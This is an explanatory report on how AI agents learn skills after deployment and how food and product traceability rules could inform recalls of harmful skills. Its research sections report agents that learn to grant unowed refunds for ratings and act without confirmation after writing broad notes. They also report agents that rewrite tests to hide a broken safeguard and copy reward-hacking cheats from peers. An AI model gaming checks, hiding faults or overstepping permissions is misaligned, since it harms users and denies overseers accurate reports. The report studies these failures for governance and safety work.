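# Traceability and recall duties for skills that AI agents learn after deployment

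## What do deployed agents learn on their own, and where is it stored?

An AI agent is a computer system that can use tools to take actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments. The provider is the company that develops an agent and supplies it under its own name, and the deployer is the organisation or person that puts the agent to use. When a software firm sells a customer-support agent to a shop, the firm is the provider and the shop is the deployer.

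Most agents reset after each task and discard whatever they found out while doing it, as Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Always-On Agents*. Some agents now write themselves notes, save code or update the model they run on, and they act differently on later tasks as a result. A learned skill is a reusable way of acting that an agent acquires after deployment and keeps for later tasks. Ding and colleagues regard the step from resetting to retaining as a change in kind, because a stored item can authorise later actions. An agent may repeat a procedure that worked before, even though it no longer fits the situation.

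Food, vehicles, consumer goods and medical devices all have rules for products that prove harmful after sale, and three terms from those rules matter here. Traceability is the ability to follow an item back to its source and forward to everyone who received it. A recall is action to take back, repair or disable a product that has already reached its users. A withdrawal stops further supply of a product that has not yet reached them. All three are easy to picture for a carton of milk, but how they would work for a learned skill depends largely on where the skill is stored, who can read it and how many copies exist.

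### Four places where a lesson can persist

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, give the learning process a compact form. They treat an agent as four components, θ = (M, mem, T, W): the language model at its core, its memory, its tools and its workflow, meaning the order of steps and the division of work among agents. During a task the agent produces a trajectory τ, the full sequence of situations it met and actions it took. Feedback r follows, either from outside, such as a test result or a customer's rating, or from the agent's own critique of its work. An update function f then yields the new components:

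θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

The agent starts its next task from θ′, so what it has already learned affects what it does, what feedback it gets and what it learns next. An old skill is usually the result of a chain of experiences, and anyone tracing its origin has to follow that chain.

Suppose a coding agent finds that a project's tests fail unless it starts the database first. That lesson could be stored in any of the four components. The agent could write a note in its memory, or save a script that starts the database and then runs the tests. A program that arranges the agent's work could add "start database" as a fixed step. Or further training on successful runs could change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model tends to start databases unprompted.

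Researchers have built systems of all four types, and Shao and colleagues tested several of them. The Absolute-Zero model invents coding tasks, solves them and trains on the results. AgentNet saves records of successful and failed attempts and gives the agent the relevant ones when a new task comes in. In Alita, the agent writes its own tools and wraps them for reuse. AFlow searches through possible workflows, each written as code, and keeps those that perform well. People can do very different things with what an agent has learned, depending on which of the four places it is stored in.

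| Where the lesson sits | Read it? | Edit it? | Copy it? | Delete it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | No; only tests of behaviour give indirect evidence | Only through more training | Yes, as a whole model; a trained add-on works only with a compatible model | No reliable way to take out a single lesson |
| Memory | Yes, usually as text | Usually | Yes | Yes for the entry itself; summaries made from it may survive |
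| Tools and skill files | Yes, line by line | Yes | Yes, wherever the same software runs | Yes for the file; copies elsewhere remain |
| Workflow | Yes, if it takes the form of code or a diagram | Yes, though later steps may depend on the changed one | Yes, together with the tools and agents it calls | By restoring an earlier arrangement |

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) distinguishes mainly between what is stored in the weights and what is stored elsewhere. Someone can delete a harmful document that an agent looks up, but removing a harmful pattern that training has put into the weights requires modifying the model's parameters, and nobody knows how to do this reliably. The contrast holds, but it makes written lessons look easier to remove than they are. Ding and colleagues point out that the content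 of a deleted record can survive in derived items, which are the summaries, plans, skills and copies the agent made from it. An agent that writes freely produces many of them.

### The life of a skill

In *Dynamic Agent Skills*, Li (2026) surveyed 124 papers, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026, and found six meanings of "skill". A skill may be an executable program or a lesson in ordinary language ("start the database before running the tests"). It may be a package in the SKILL.md format, which is a folder with a short description for finding the skill, fuller instructions for using it and, optionally, code. It may also be a change in the model's weights, often in a small trained add-on called an adapter. The other two meanings, which Li treats as borderline, are a stored record of a past task and a bare label for something an agent can supposedly do.

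Li also calls a function a tool if a programmer supplies it and the agent only decides when to call it, but calls the same function a skill if the agent proposed it, maintains it and revises it from experience. A recall duty would need a distinction like this, because a supplied tool already has a maker and a release process.

A skill starts with evidence. For the database lesson, this is the record of failed and successful test runs. In other cases it may be a reward, a user's correction or signals from many users at once. The agent or a separate program turns the evidence into a proposal, or draft skill. Drafts tend to be too narrow or too broad. A draft that names a particular database by its address is useless in the next project, and one with the instruction "always start all services first" will cause trouble where it does not apply.

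Some systems then check the draft skill before admitting it. Running it against tests gives a precise but narrow result, since a script that works in one project may fail in the next. A second language model used as a judge can assess much more, but its standards can drift, and a draft can score well without being good. Other systems admit the skill first and then monitor whether it helps. Li writes that this is realistic and takes few resources, but a harmful skill may be in use for some time before enough evidence builds up against it.

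A draft that passes enters the skill library, from which one or more agents load skills. Li considers this admission step the most important boundary in the cycle, because agents can produce plausible drafts with almost no effort. Besides admitting or rejecting a skill, a system can quarantine it or take it on trial. PSN, a research system in the survey, reverts a trial change when success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20%. Where many customers' agents load from the same library, admission is the nearest equivalent to a product leaving the factory.

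Skills are then stored in a flat list, or in a tree or graph that records which skills depend on which. A stored skill does nothing until a search step retrieves it for a task. Retrieval gets harder as the library grows. In one controlled study that Li cites, results declined sharply beyond roughly 64 to 128 skills. For tracing, therefore, three groups can differ in size: deployers with access to a library, those whose agents have loaded a given skill, and those whose agents have acted on it.

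Skills also change after admission. An agent or a maintenance program may patch a skill, merge it with another, split it or retire it. Revision can do harm even without bad intent or bad data. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models repeatedly rewrote expert skills without feedback. After thirty rounds, agents that used the rewritten skills scored 15 points lower on average on the benchmark SkillsBench. The text in use a month after admission may differ a good deal from the text that passed the check.

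The last step is sharing, in which a skill may pass to other agents, to other users or, through further training, from a file into a model's weights. SkillClaw, a research system in Li's survey, uses the interactions of many users to improve one shared set of skills over successive rounds of deployment. Each of these steps adds to a skill's lineage, the record of which experiences and earlier versions it came from and which later skills came from it. Li's formal description of a skill has seven parts: when it applies, its body, when it stops, how other programs call it, how it may be edited, how it may be checked, and its lineage. Ordinary version control records only part of the lineage, because it shows who changed a file and when but not which task or check justified the change.

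### Which products already learn in use

Much of this is still research. Li describes many existing libraries as static, with skills that were written once and have not been connected to evidence of how they perform. In January 2026, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote that continual learning at scale had not arrived for frontier models and was probably still some way off. It defined continual learning as learning that changes the model's weights while the model serves users, and explicitly excluded memory.

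Two months later Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, described this sort of loop in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. (Daily Dose of Data Science dates the description to March 2026.) The company trains its coding model, Composer, on live use. It collects billions of tokens, or word fragments, from users' interactions with the current version. It then converts their reactions into rewards, calculates new values for all the weights, and runs evaluations on the updated model to check for significant regressions. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version. One cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the previous version, the agent's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

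The January statement was partly right, because Composer is a specialised model and Cursor still releases it in distinct, tested versions. But the statement relied on the model staying frozen for several months, and that period has shrunk to an afternoon. Evaluators can test each new version as a whole, but they have little room to approve individual lessons because the weights contain no list of what users taught the model.

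Learning in files and memory has spread more widely, and products differ mainly in whether a person sees a lesson before it takes effect. Hermes Agent, an open agent from Nous Research, is at the permissive end. It is instructed to record any non-trivial workflow as a skill, for instance after it works around errors or a user corrects it. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, "by default the agent writes skills freely", including during a background review that runs after a turn of conversation. Users can switch on a gate that holds every addition, change or deletion of a skill until they accept or reject it.

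According to the Hermes documentation, users can direct new skills into a folder that a whole fleet of agents shares, and any agent with write access to that folder can change the skills in it for everyone. Users can also publish skills for others to install. Nous Research wants skills to contain lessons and no logs, so dates, quoted conversation and accounts of incidents stay out of the text. This keeps skills short and general, but it also means that a skill the agent wrote itself will contain few clues to its origin, and anyone tracing it must look in other records. For skills from third-party addresses, Hermes does record the source, the time, the scan results and a hash, which is a fingerprint of the exact content.

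Anthropic's service for running agents stores memories as files, which several agents can share. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes an audit log that links each memory to the agent and session it came from. Developers can return to an earlier version or redact content from the history. Netflix and the retailer Rakuten are among the users. In May 2026 Anthropic added a scheduled process called dreaming, as a research preview. Dreaming goes through past sessions, looks for recurring mistakes and for workflows that several agents have converged on, and reorganises the memory accordingly. Developers can review the changes first or let them take effect automatically, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn* reports that the process can read up to 100 sessions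 and builds a new memory without changing the old one, so developers would still have the old copy if they needed to undo a bad lesson.

ChatGPT users can review what it remembers after it has stored it. The first version of its memory, in 2024, held what users asked it to remember. According to Digital Applied (2026), the current version, which OpenAI calls Dreaming V3, no longer relies mainly on those requests and instead uses a background process to build a memory from many conversations. Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* describes a summary of this memory that users can read and correct. A separate control shows some of the memories and past chats behind a given answer, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Each memory concerns one user, so the effects of a bad one are limited.

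Decagon, which sells customer service agents, is an example of strict control over what agents learn. In June 2026 it launched Duet Autopilot, an agent that improves its customer service agents. According to *Decagon Has Launched Duet Autopilot to Automate AI Self-Improvement* (Harrie, 2026), the system finds problems in live conversations, drafts an update, tests it against earlier cases and simulated customers, and then presents the exact changes to a person for approval. A provider that works this way has a version number and an approval for every change before anything goes wrong. If skills take effect without review, the provider may first learn of one from a complaint.

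### An invented case

Shao and colleagues sketch a service agent that comes to associate refunds with good ratings and starts offering refunds nobody asked for. In a hypothetical case, a provider runs a skill library for 400 retailers. Its customer-support agent has learned from customer ratings to grant refunds that are not owed, and this habit has entered the library as a skill. So far 120 retailers have loaded the skill, 110 on the provider's servers and 10 on their own. At 30 of those 120 (27 hosted by the provider and 3 self-hosted), the agent has since written further skills from it. A withdrawal would be enough for the 280 retailers that have not loaded the skill. The other 120 need a recall, and at 30 of them, deleting the original file would leave the derived skills in place.

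## What can go wrong with a skill that an agent taught itself?

Shao and colleagues saw a refund habit like the one in the invented case when they simulated 100 rounds of customer service with no attacker. Their agent, running on the model Qwen2.5-72B, remembered its past cases and the ratings that followed. Every ten rounds they asked it ten test questions. Its behaviour held steady for most of that time but suddenly became much less safe at round 60. According to the logs, the agent had granted a customer one unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating, and from then on it treated refunds as a way to earn ratings.

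### Repeating whatever earned a good rating

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a history of earlier actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of the cases, leading models of the time such as GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before, although it now harmed the user or the business. In one medical case, an agent reassured a user with a gunshot wound and suggested deep breaths. Without the memory, none of the seven models did anything unsafe. An instruction to treat memories only as references lowered the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Because the researchers wrote these histories by hand, the figures measure how easily a misleading record sways a model, not how often such records arise in real use.

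Two later benchmarks found similar problems. *MemEvoBench* (2026) tested nine models and found that misleading memories led to unsafe behaviour, which biased user feedback made worse over time. Correcting the memory helped more than adding safety instructions. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with memory kept between games and the solution hidden where a model could find it. Three models sometimes found the solution, often only after several games, and a model that had used it once almost always did so again. Two others never used it.

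### Learning to act without learning when to stop

In tests by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B became less safe after three rounds of fixing software bugs, during which it stored strategies. With those strategies in view, it refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The model's weights had not changed. Agents that altered their own models also became less safe in these tests.

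*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in seven models. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, and then faced harmful requests. On one web benchmark, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o. Longer prompts can also distract a model. To test whether length explained the rise, the researchers replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length. Claude's rate went back to 17%, which suggests that the content of the experience caused the rise. The experience was mostly steps for completing tasks, with little about when to refrain. Adding examples of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then also refused harmless requests.

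Newer models have replaced all of these. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on recent ones. An agent first did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an old to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the agent wrote itself a note. The researchers then loaded the note into a fresh session with a high-stakes task, such as a large payment, where checking its surroundings would have shown the agent a reason to ask first. They counted how often it went ahead without asking.

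In another experiment, each agent correctly repaired ten outdated software tests, then met a correct test that was failing because a safeguard was broken. The right response was to report the broken safeguard, but the agents often rewrote the test so that it passed. In one case, the rewritten test checked that a user with an unknown role could delete data.

| Model | Acts without asking: no memory | Acts without asking: own notes | Hides broken safeguard: no memory | Hides broken safeguard: own notes |
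|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | under 1% | 79% | 11% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | under 1% | 58% | 12% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 39% | 3% | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1% | 16% | 5% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1% | 5% | 0% | 5% |

The first pair of columns covers everyday tasks; rates on coding tasks were similar. Fable 5 did best by far, although a safety filter ended 39% of its safeguard sessions with notes, and those sessions count as harmless. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 hid the broken safeguard in 36% of sessions without memory and 96% with notes. The problem persists in newer models, though its size now varies enormously between them. Liang and colleagues designed the scenarios to bring out failures and tested mostly one family of models, so these rates, too, do not describe everyday use.

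One problem is that agents often write notes that are broader than the user's instruction, as was the case for 93% of 599 notes. For example, permission to skip one confirmation tends to become a standing rule. But even narrowly worded notes led to unsafe actions 79% of the time, compared with 86% for the broadest, so a reviewer could find a note reasonable and miss the danger. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of 683 papers, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a general pattern in which legitimate information becomes unsafe when an agent reuses it beyond the conditions in which it was valid.

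### Flawed tools and lost knowledge

A self-made tool can be dangerous even when the agent means to use it for the right job. Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive, and might write a tool to do so. It then had to unpack a second archive, which could contain a file path crafted to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average. The causes included flaws in the tool itself and the use of sound tools without the necessary checks.

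Tools written for safety have the same weakness. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) describes agents that focus so much on what a protective tool should detect that they overlook vulnerabilities in its code. The paper adds a separate auditing agent that checks each tool for ten kinds of flaw and tries to repair it in up to three rounds. Tools that still fail never enter the library. Four outside security researchers inspected the tools independently, and their findings closely matched the auditor's.

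Rewriting damages skills more gradually. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues told a model to find problems in a skill and improve it, but gave it no tasks, results or judgements to go by. Scores on SkillsBench fell by 15 points over thirty rounds, with an average loss of 7.1 points after the first rewrite alone. The model could draw only on the existing text and on what it would have written about the topic anyway.

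To find out what models would write on their own, Guo and colleagues had each of six models write ten skills from a one-sentence topic, without seeing the expert's version. They then compared each item in the expert's skill, such as a step or a command, with these ten drafts. Items that appeared in all ten survived thirty rewrites 84.2% of the time, while items that appeared in none survived only 23.1% of the time. The rewriting model tends to replace an expert's unusual instruction with the usual one. Each rewrite is based only on the previous version, so a lost item rarely comes back. A retailer's own exception to its refund policy, for example, would be at risk.

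The researchers then put lost items back into the final versions. Restoring the items that models never wrote on their own recovered 8.8 of the 14.6 points lost, twice as much as restoring the other lost items. This is strong evidence that the missing expert knowledge caused much of the decline. On a benchmark of medical calculations, models did slightly worse with the rewritten skills (78.7%) than with no skill (81.1%). Guo and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test for dangerous behaviour, but in medicine an inaccurate answer may itself be dangerous. Because rewriting can make a skill worse, two deployers using a skill of the same name may also have versions of very different quality.

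### How a bad habit spreads between agents

An agent can pick up a habit without loading the skill behind it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes one such habit, cheating on programming problems. Each problem came with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the test and to report the fault if they could not finish. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required.

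Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams, agents could read their teammates' code from the previous round, and code that had passed the tests was labeled as accepted. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

A larger experiment used twelve networks of 256 agents each. Each network had one planted agent that cheated in every round. Every agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, this time without labels. On the first problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

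A recall limited to deployers that loaded a harmful skill may therefore miss some affected agents. In the invented case, 120 retailers have loaded the refund skill. If agents at the other 280 can read records of refunds the skill approved, the provider would have to check those agents too. Searching for copies of the skill file would not be enough, since every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code.

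Marking the skill as bad may not be enough either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. When a cheat had already been accepted, adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the decision reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Vaid did not test whether deleting the cheat from the record would have worked better. It also matters how early a cheat is caught. After a warning from an honest agent, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted it.

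An agent exposed to a bad habit may not keep it. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even in the 84 trials with an accepted cheat in view. None of the 3,055 agents in the networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem. Within a single conversation, however, the habit carried over to a new problem, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat also cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. A provider with limited time should probably start with the shared records that agents are still reading.

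### What the gains are worth

Providers let agents learn because learning often makes them more useful. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 combinations of agents and learning methods, and in 15 of them learning raised the share of harmless tasks completed. *SkillVine* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that keeps earlier versions of a skill library, tries out different lines of development and accepts a change only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. The method beat six others in nine of ten comparisons. The paper also cites a study in which growing a library to 202 skills lowered performance by up to 21%, largely because agents picked the wrong skill.

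Some of the best-known figures on the benefits of skills do not apply to skills that agents teach themselves. Guo and colleagues cite an average gain of 16.6 points on SkillsBench from curated skills. Skills that agents wrote for themselves did not reproduce that gain, and in some cases agents did better without any skills.

A skill can also help an agent complete more work while making it take more harmful actions, and a provider that looked only at completed work would keep such a skill. Mao and colleagues mixed malicious tasks into the agents' experience and then gave them harmless work in a new session. In two combinations, the first three malicious tasks raised the share of harmless work completed from 30.0% to 55.3%, and the share of tasks with harmful actions from 16.0% to 35.3%.

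This study also gives the best reason not to be alarmed. When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, harmful actions in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5% on average. Liang and colleagues found far higher rates after harmless work, but they chose later tasks for which the learned lesson was wrong. The danger from ordinary learning seems to depend heavily on how much the situation where a skill is used differs from the one where it was learned. Large differences are more likely when hundreds of businesses share a skill library.

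### Which harms could testing before release have caught?

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that once a system learns from use, each copy develops differently, so evaluators can't test one version and assume, as they usually do, that the result holds for every user afterwards. They still see a role for testing before release, when a provider could run an agent through many simulated experiences to find out what it might become. The provider could then monitor the agent's development after release.

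Tests of that kind could have caught much of what went wrong here. In the experiments by Zhao and by Liang, agents first gained harmless experience and then took a safety test. Without memory, Sonnet 4.6 and Fable 5 both looked safe in the everyday tasks, and the gap between 79% and 5% appeared only in the safety test. Providers could also test agents in teams, where Vaid found most of the cheating.

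Other faults first appear when the agent writes the skill, so the provider has to look for them before admitting the skill to the library. Code audits can find insecure tools, and comparing a rewritten skill with the expert's original can show what the rewrite left out. Such checks can also reduce the amount of harmless work the agent completes. Mao and colleagues built a system that removes unsafe passages from new skills and retires skills after harmful results. It cut harmful actions in new sessions from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the share of harmless work completed fell from 53.3% to 40.7%. With a second version, which also checked that repaired skills still worked, the harmful action rate was 5.3% and the share of harmless work completed was 52.0%.

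A skill that passed thorough tests can become unsafe when the rules change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, had models repeatedly rewrite access-control programs to make them more efficient. Every accepted version passed the full set of tests. One way to save work was to check a user's permission once, store the answer and check again only when the user's access token changed. This was safe until the researchers added a rule that let someone else withdraw the permission without changing the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions. The original programs, which checked every time, remained correct. Programs optimised by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to block permitted work instead, and those by Qwen3 Coder stayed correct.

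Tests before release could not have covered a rule that nobody had thought of yet, but repeating the tests afterwards helped. In a second experiment, systems that still ranked programs by their old scores kept an unsafe program in 22 of 48 runs, although a correct one was available each time. Systems that used updated scores chose a program that passed the new tests in all 48 runs, but further tests found that three of those programs were unsafe.

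The refund that changed the service agent's behaviour falls between these cases. A provider could have discovered in a simulation that the agent might learn from high ratings to give money away, but could not have predicted which customer would trigger this or when. Pacchiardi and colleagues write that evaluators should ideally test a system after each change, but that this is infeasible when the system changes often and differently for each user. A shared library is easier to test because the provider can test one new version for everyone, much as Cursor does with its coding model about every five hours.

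## How do food and product rules trace an item to its source and to its buyers?

When a skill in a shared library proves harmful, as in the invented refund case, the provider has to find out where it came from and which retailers have it. Food companies face the same two questions when their products make people ill. EU law requires each food company to know its direct suppliers and business customers. A newer US rule would also require companies to pass on a batch code with the food, but the government does not enforce it yet.

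### One step back, one step forward

Since 2005, Article 18 of Regulation (EC) No 178/2002, the EU's general food law, has required food businesses to be able to name everyone who supplied them with food, ingredients or food-producing animals, and every business they supplied. They must give these names to the authorities on demand. A cheese maker, for example, must know which dairy sold it milk and which wholesaler bought its cheese, but not which farms supplied the dairy or which shops the wholesaler serves. The shops need not record who bought the cheese.

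Companies can take much of this information from invoices and delivery notes they already keep, and none has to reveal its whole supply chain to a competitor. The weakness is that Article 18 does not expressly require a business to record which incoming goods went into which outgoing ones. A salad factory that bought lettuce from ten farms in a week can comply by naming all ten, even if it doesn't know whose lettuce is in a given bag. Other EU rules close part of this gap by requiring a batch mark on most packaged food and requiring suppliers of meat, fish and other animal products to give the buyer a batch reference.

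The United States had a similar one-step rule but exempted farms and restaurants, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration's Food Traceability Rule* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then had the Institute of Food Technologists run mock investigations. The institute started from several shops and tried to find a common producer for each of several foods: tomatoes, and the chicken, peanuts and crushed red pepper in processed foods. Many companies had systems that could support some tracing, but they lacked a common vocabulary and standard records. The FDA concluded that one-step records were not always enough to connect shops and restaurants to a common supplier, partly because it could not link what a company received to what that company sent out.

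### A code that travels with the food

The FDA completed its Food Traceability Rule in November 2022. The rule applies to listed foods, including leafy greens, some soft cheeses, shell eggs and nut butters. It covers more than 323,000 US businesses, including farms and restaurants, which an earlier rule left out.

FDA's *FSMA Final Rule on Requirements for Additional Traceability Records for Certain Foods* requires companies to make records at points in the supply chain called critical tracking events. These events are harvesting, cooling, first packing, the first receipt on land of food from a fishing vessel, shipping, receiving and transformation. Transformation means processing a food or changing it in some other way, such as by mixing or repacking it. The facts that a company must record at each event, such as the date, place and quantity, are called key data elements.

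One of these elements is the traceability lot code. A lot is a batch of goods made under the same conditions, and the code identifies the lot in the records of the company that assigned the code. For lettuce, the company that first packs it assigns the code. Everyone who later ships or receives the lettuce must pass on the same code, and only a company that transforms the food may replace the code.

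Records must also identify the place where a company assigned the code. Katherine Vierk, who leads the FDA's work on tracing, said at a June 2026 meeting that the code and this place together let investigators get more quickly to points where contamination could have occurred (FDA transcript, *Challenges and Solutions in Lot Level Food Traceability*, 2026). Each company still records only its direct suppliers and customers, much as in the EU, and Congress prohibited the FDA from demanding a food's full history. But an investigator who finds a code in a shop's records can go straight to the factory that assigned it, without tracing the food through the wholesalers in between.

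Each company also needs a traceability plan that describes how it keeps records, recognises listed foods and assigns codes, and names someone who can answer questions. Farms must include a map with the coordinates of their fields. Companies must give the FDA records within 24 hours of a request unless the agency agrees to a longer period. During an outbreak, the FDA can demand most of this information as a sortable spreadsheet.

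### Tracing a bag of salad

Suppose a farm harvests romaine lettuce from its north field and cools it. A packer boxes the lettuce and assigns it the code A1. A salad factory buys A1 and also B1, a lot from a different farm. On Monday it washes, cuts and mixes some of each. Neither code describes the mixture, so the factory gives the bags a new code, S1, and records that S1 contains A1 and B1. On Tuesday it mixes the rest of A1 with lot B2 from a third farm and labels those bags S2. The bags reach shops through a distribution centre, and every shipping and receiving record along the way includes S1 or S2.

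Two weeks later, people fall ill in two cities, and interviews point to bagged salad from two shops. One shop had received S1 and the other S2. Investigators trace both codes to the same factory, whose records show that A1 went into S1 and S2. The packer of A1 then directs them to the north field.

Next they trace A1 forward and find that the packer also sold a few boxes of it to a restaurant supplier, so the recall has to cover those boxes as well as S1 and S2. The sound lettuce from B1 and B2 in the mixed bags is lost too, but whatever else those two farms sold can stay on the shelves.

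With only one-step records, the shops would name the distribution centre, the centre would name every factory that had recently sent it salad, and each factory would name all its farms. Investigators might still find the right factory, but they could not tell which days' bags to recall. In a simplified example from the Congressional Research Service, investigators trace food from a grocery store and two restaurants back to 15 growers, packers and distributors, and must search all their records to find the one grower that supplied all three.

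An outbreak in the summer of 2026 shows how many people can fall ill before a trace is complete. Shredded iceberg lettuce, served at Taco Bell restaurants and sold elsewhere, infected people with the intestinal parasite Cyclospora. According to the *Investigation Update* (2026) from the CDC, the US public health agency, the first of these illnesses began on 14 June, and by 13 July the agency knew of more than 400 cases in four states. According to the FDA's *Investigation of Multistate Outbreak of Cyclospora Illnesses* (2026), the FDA announced on 16 July that its tracing had converged on a single supplier, and that supplier, Taylor Farms de Mexico, began a recall the next day. The final count was 12,883 confirmed cases and two deaths, and most of the patients had fallen ill before the recall.

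In *The Traceability Rule dies or lives on Dec. 11*, Marler (2026), a lawyer who represents many of the patients, writes that tracing took weeks. He blames much of the delay on records between packer and restaurant that probably lacked a matching lot code. Those records plausibly explain part of the delay, but they can't explain all of it, because the FDA could not start tracing until it had a suspect food. Officials can need up to six weeks to determine that a sick person belongs to a Cyclospora outbreak, and lot codes don't shorten that wait.

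In a statement reproduced in CIDRAP's *After withdrawing false-positive test, FDA says Taylor Farms lettuce still a focus* (2026), the company said the trace pointed to one independent farm with less than 1% of the US iceberg supply, but it recalled all its iceberg lettuce from central Mexico. It may have been acting out of caution, or it may have been unable to reliably separate that farm's lettuce from the rest. Good lot records help only in the second case.

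### Numbers for single cars and implants

A batch code is precise enough for lettuce, which people eat within days. Cars stay in use for many years and change hands, so each one has its own 17-character vehicle identification number. The number encodes the maker, the main features of the model, the model year and the factory, and ends with a serial number. US manufacturers must keep a record of the first buyer. To reach later owners, they can use the states' registration records, which car owners have to keep up to date anyway.

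Some medical devices are traced individually, like cars, and others by batch, like lettuce. In the United States, most carry a unique device identifier, which despite its name does not always identify a single device. Its fixed part identifies the company and the model. A variable part can contain a batch number, a serial number or an expiry date, depending on what the manufacturer puts on the label. A pacemaker will typically have a serial number, while thousands of syringes may share a batch number. The identifier does not show who has the device unless a hospital scans it into the patient's record. For certain implants, the FDA therefore orders manufacturers to track each device to the patient and to supply the patient's name and address within ten working days of a request.

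The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied to ordinary consumer goods since December 2024. Manufacturers must mark their products with a type, batch or serial number and with their own name, postal address and electronic address. Companies must also be able to tell the authorities who supplied them with a product and which businesses they supplied, which is again the one-step design. The European Commission can require a stricter tracing system for kinds of product that may pose a serious risk.

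| Identifier | What it singles out | Who can connect it to a user |
|---|---|---|
| US traceability lot code | A batch of food | Usually nobody; shops need not record consumers |
| EU product marking | A type, a batch or one item | The seller, if it has the customer's details |
| US unique device identifier | A model, plus a batch or one device | A hospital that records it; the manufacturer for tracked implants |
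| Vehicle identification number | One vehicle | The manufacturer for the first buyer; the registration authority for the current owner |

A serial number is of little use in a recall unless someone has linked it to a person. A shop that sells a toaster for cash cannot trace the buyer, even if the toaster has a serial number. A skill that a provider hosts for a known customer is more like a car that is registered to its owner.

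### What tracing costs and how much time it saves

In its impact analysis for the 2022 rule, the FDA estimated that compliance would cost US companies about $570 million a year. The average is less than $1,800 for each business covered, though a large distribution centre would pay far more than a small restaurant. The agency put the benefit from fewer illnesses at about $780 million a year. Both figures are central estimates in ranges that run from under $100 million to over $2 billion, so the costs could exceed the health benefits. The benefit estimate also assumes that the rule would cut tracing time by more than 80%.

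The best-known measurement of tracing time comes from Walmart. In a trial that began in 2016, its staff took six days, 18 hours and 26 minutes to trace a packet of sliced mangoes to its farm. After Walmart and IBM had the companies in the supply chain enter their records in a shared database, the same search took 2.2 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because the 2.2 seconds exclude data entry, and it covers a single product whose suppliers all took part. Still, it shows that most of the week was spent finding and matching records, which companies can do in advance.

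Faster tracing can also keep recalls small. In November 2018, US officials could not yet tell which farms had produced romaine lettuce contaminated with E. coli, so they told the public not to eat any romaine. Researchers cited by the Congressional Research Service put the cost of that outbreak at $276 million to $343 million, including unsold lettuce and other supply-chain losses. That is about half of what the FDA expects all companies to spend on tracing in a year. Lot codes would have prevented only part of that cost, since the contaminated lettuce would still have made people ill and growers would still have lost some sales.

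The FDA has investigated more than 50 outbreaks since 2024, and in at least ten of them nobody identified the food that caused the illness.

### Why the US rule is on hold

Companies originally had until 20 January 2026 to comply. In March 2025 the FDA said it would give them another 30 months, and in August it proposed 20 July 2028 as the new date. That November, Congress passed a government funding act. Section 780 prohibits the FDA from spending the act's money on enforcing the rule before 20 July 2028. It also orders the agency to look for "additional flexibilities" in how companies track lots.

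Companies had told the FDA that they needed more time. The few that were nearly ready were also worried, because the quality of their records would depend on data from suppliers that were not ready. In May 2026 the FDA described the practical problems in detail in a discussion paper called *Identifying Additional Flexibilities for Satisfying the Food Traceability Rule's Lot-Level Tracking Requirement*.

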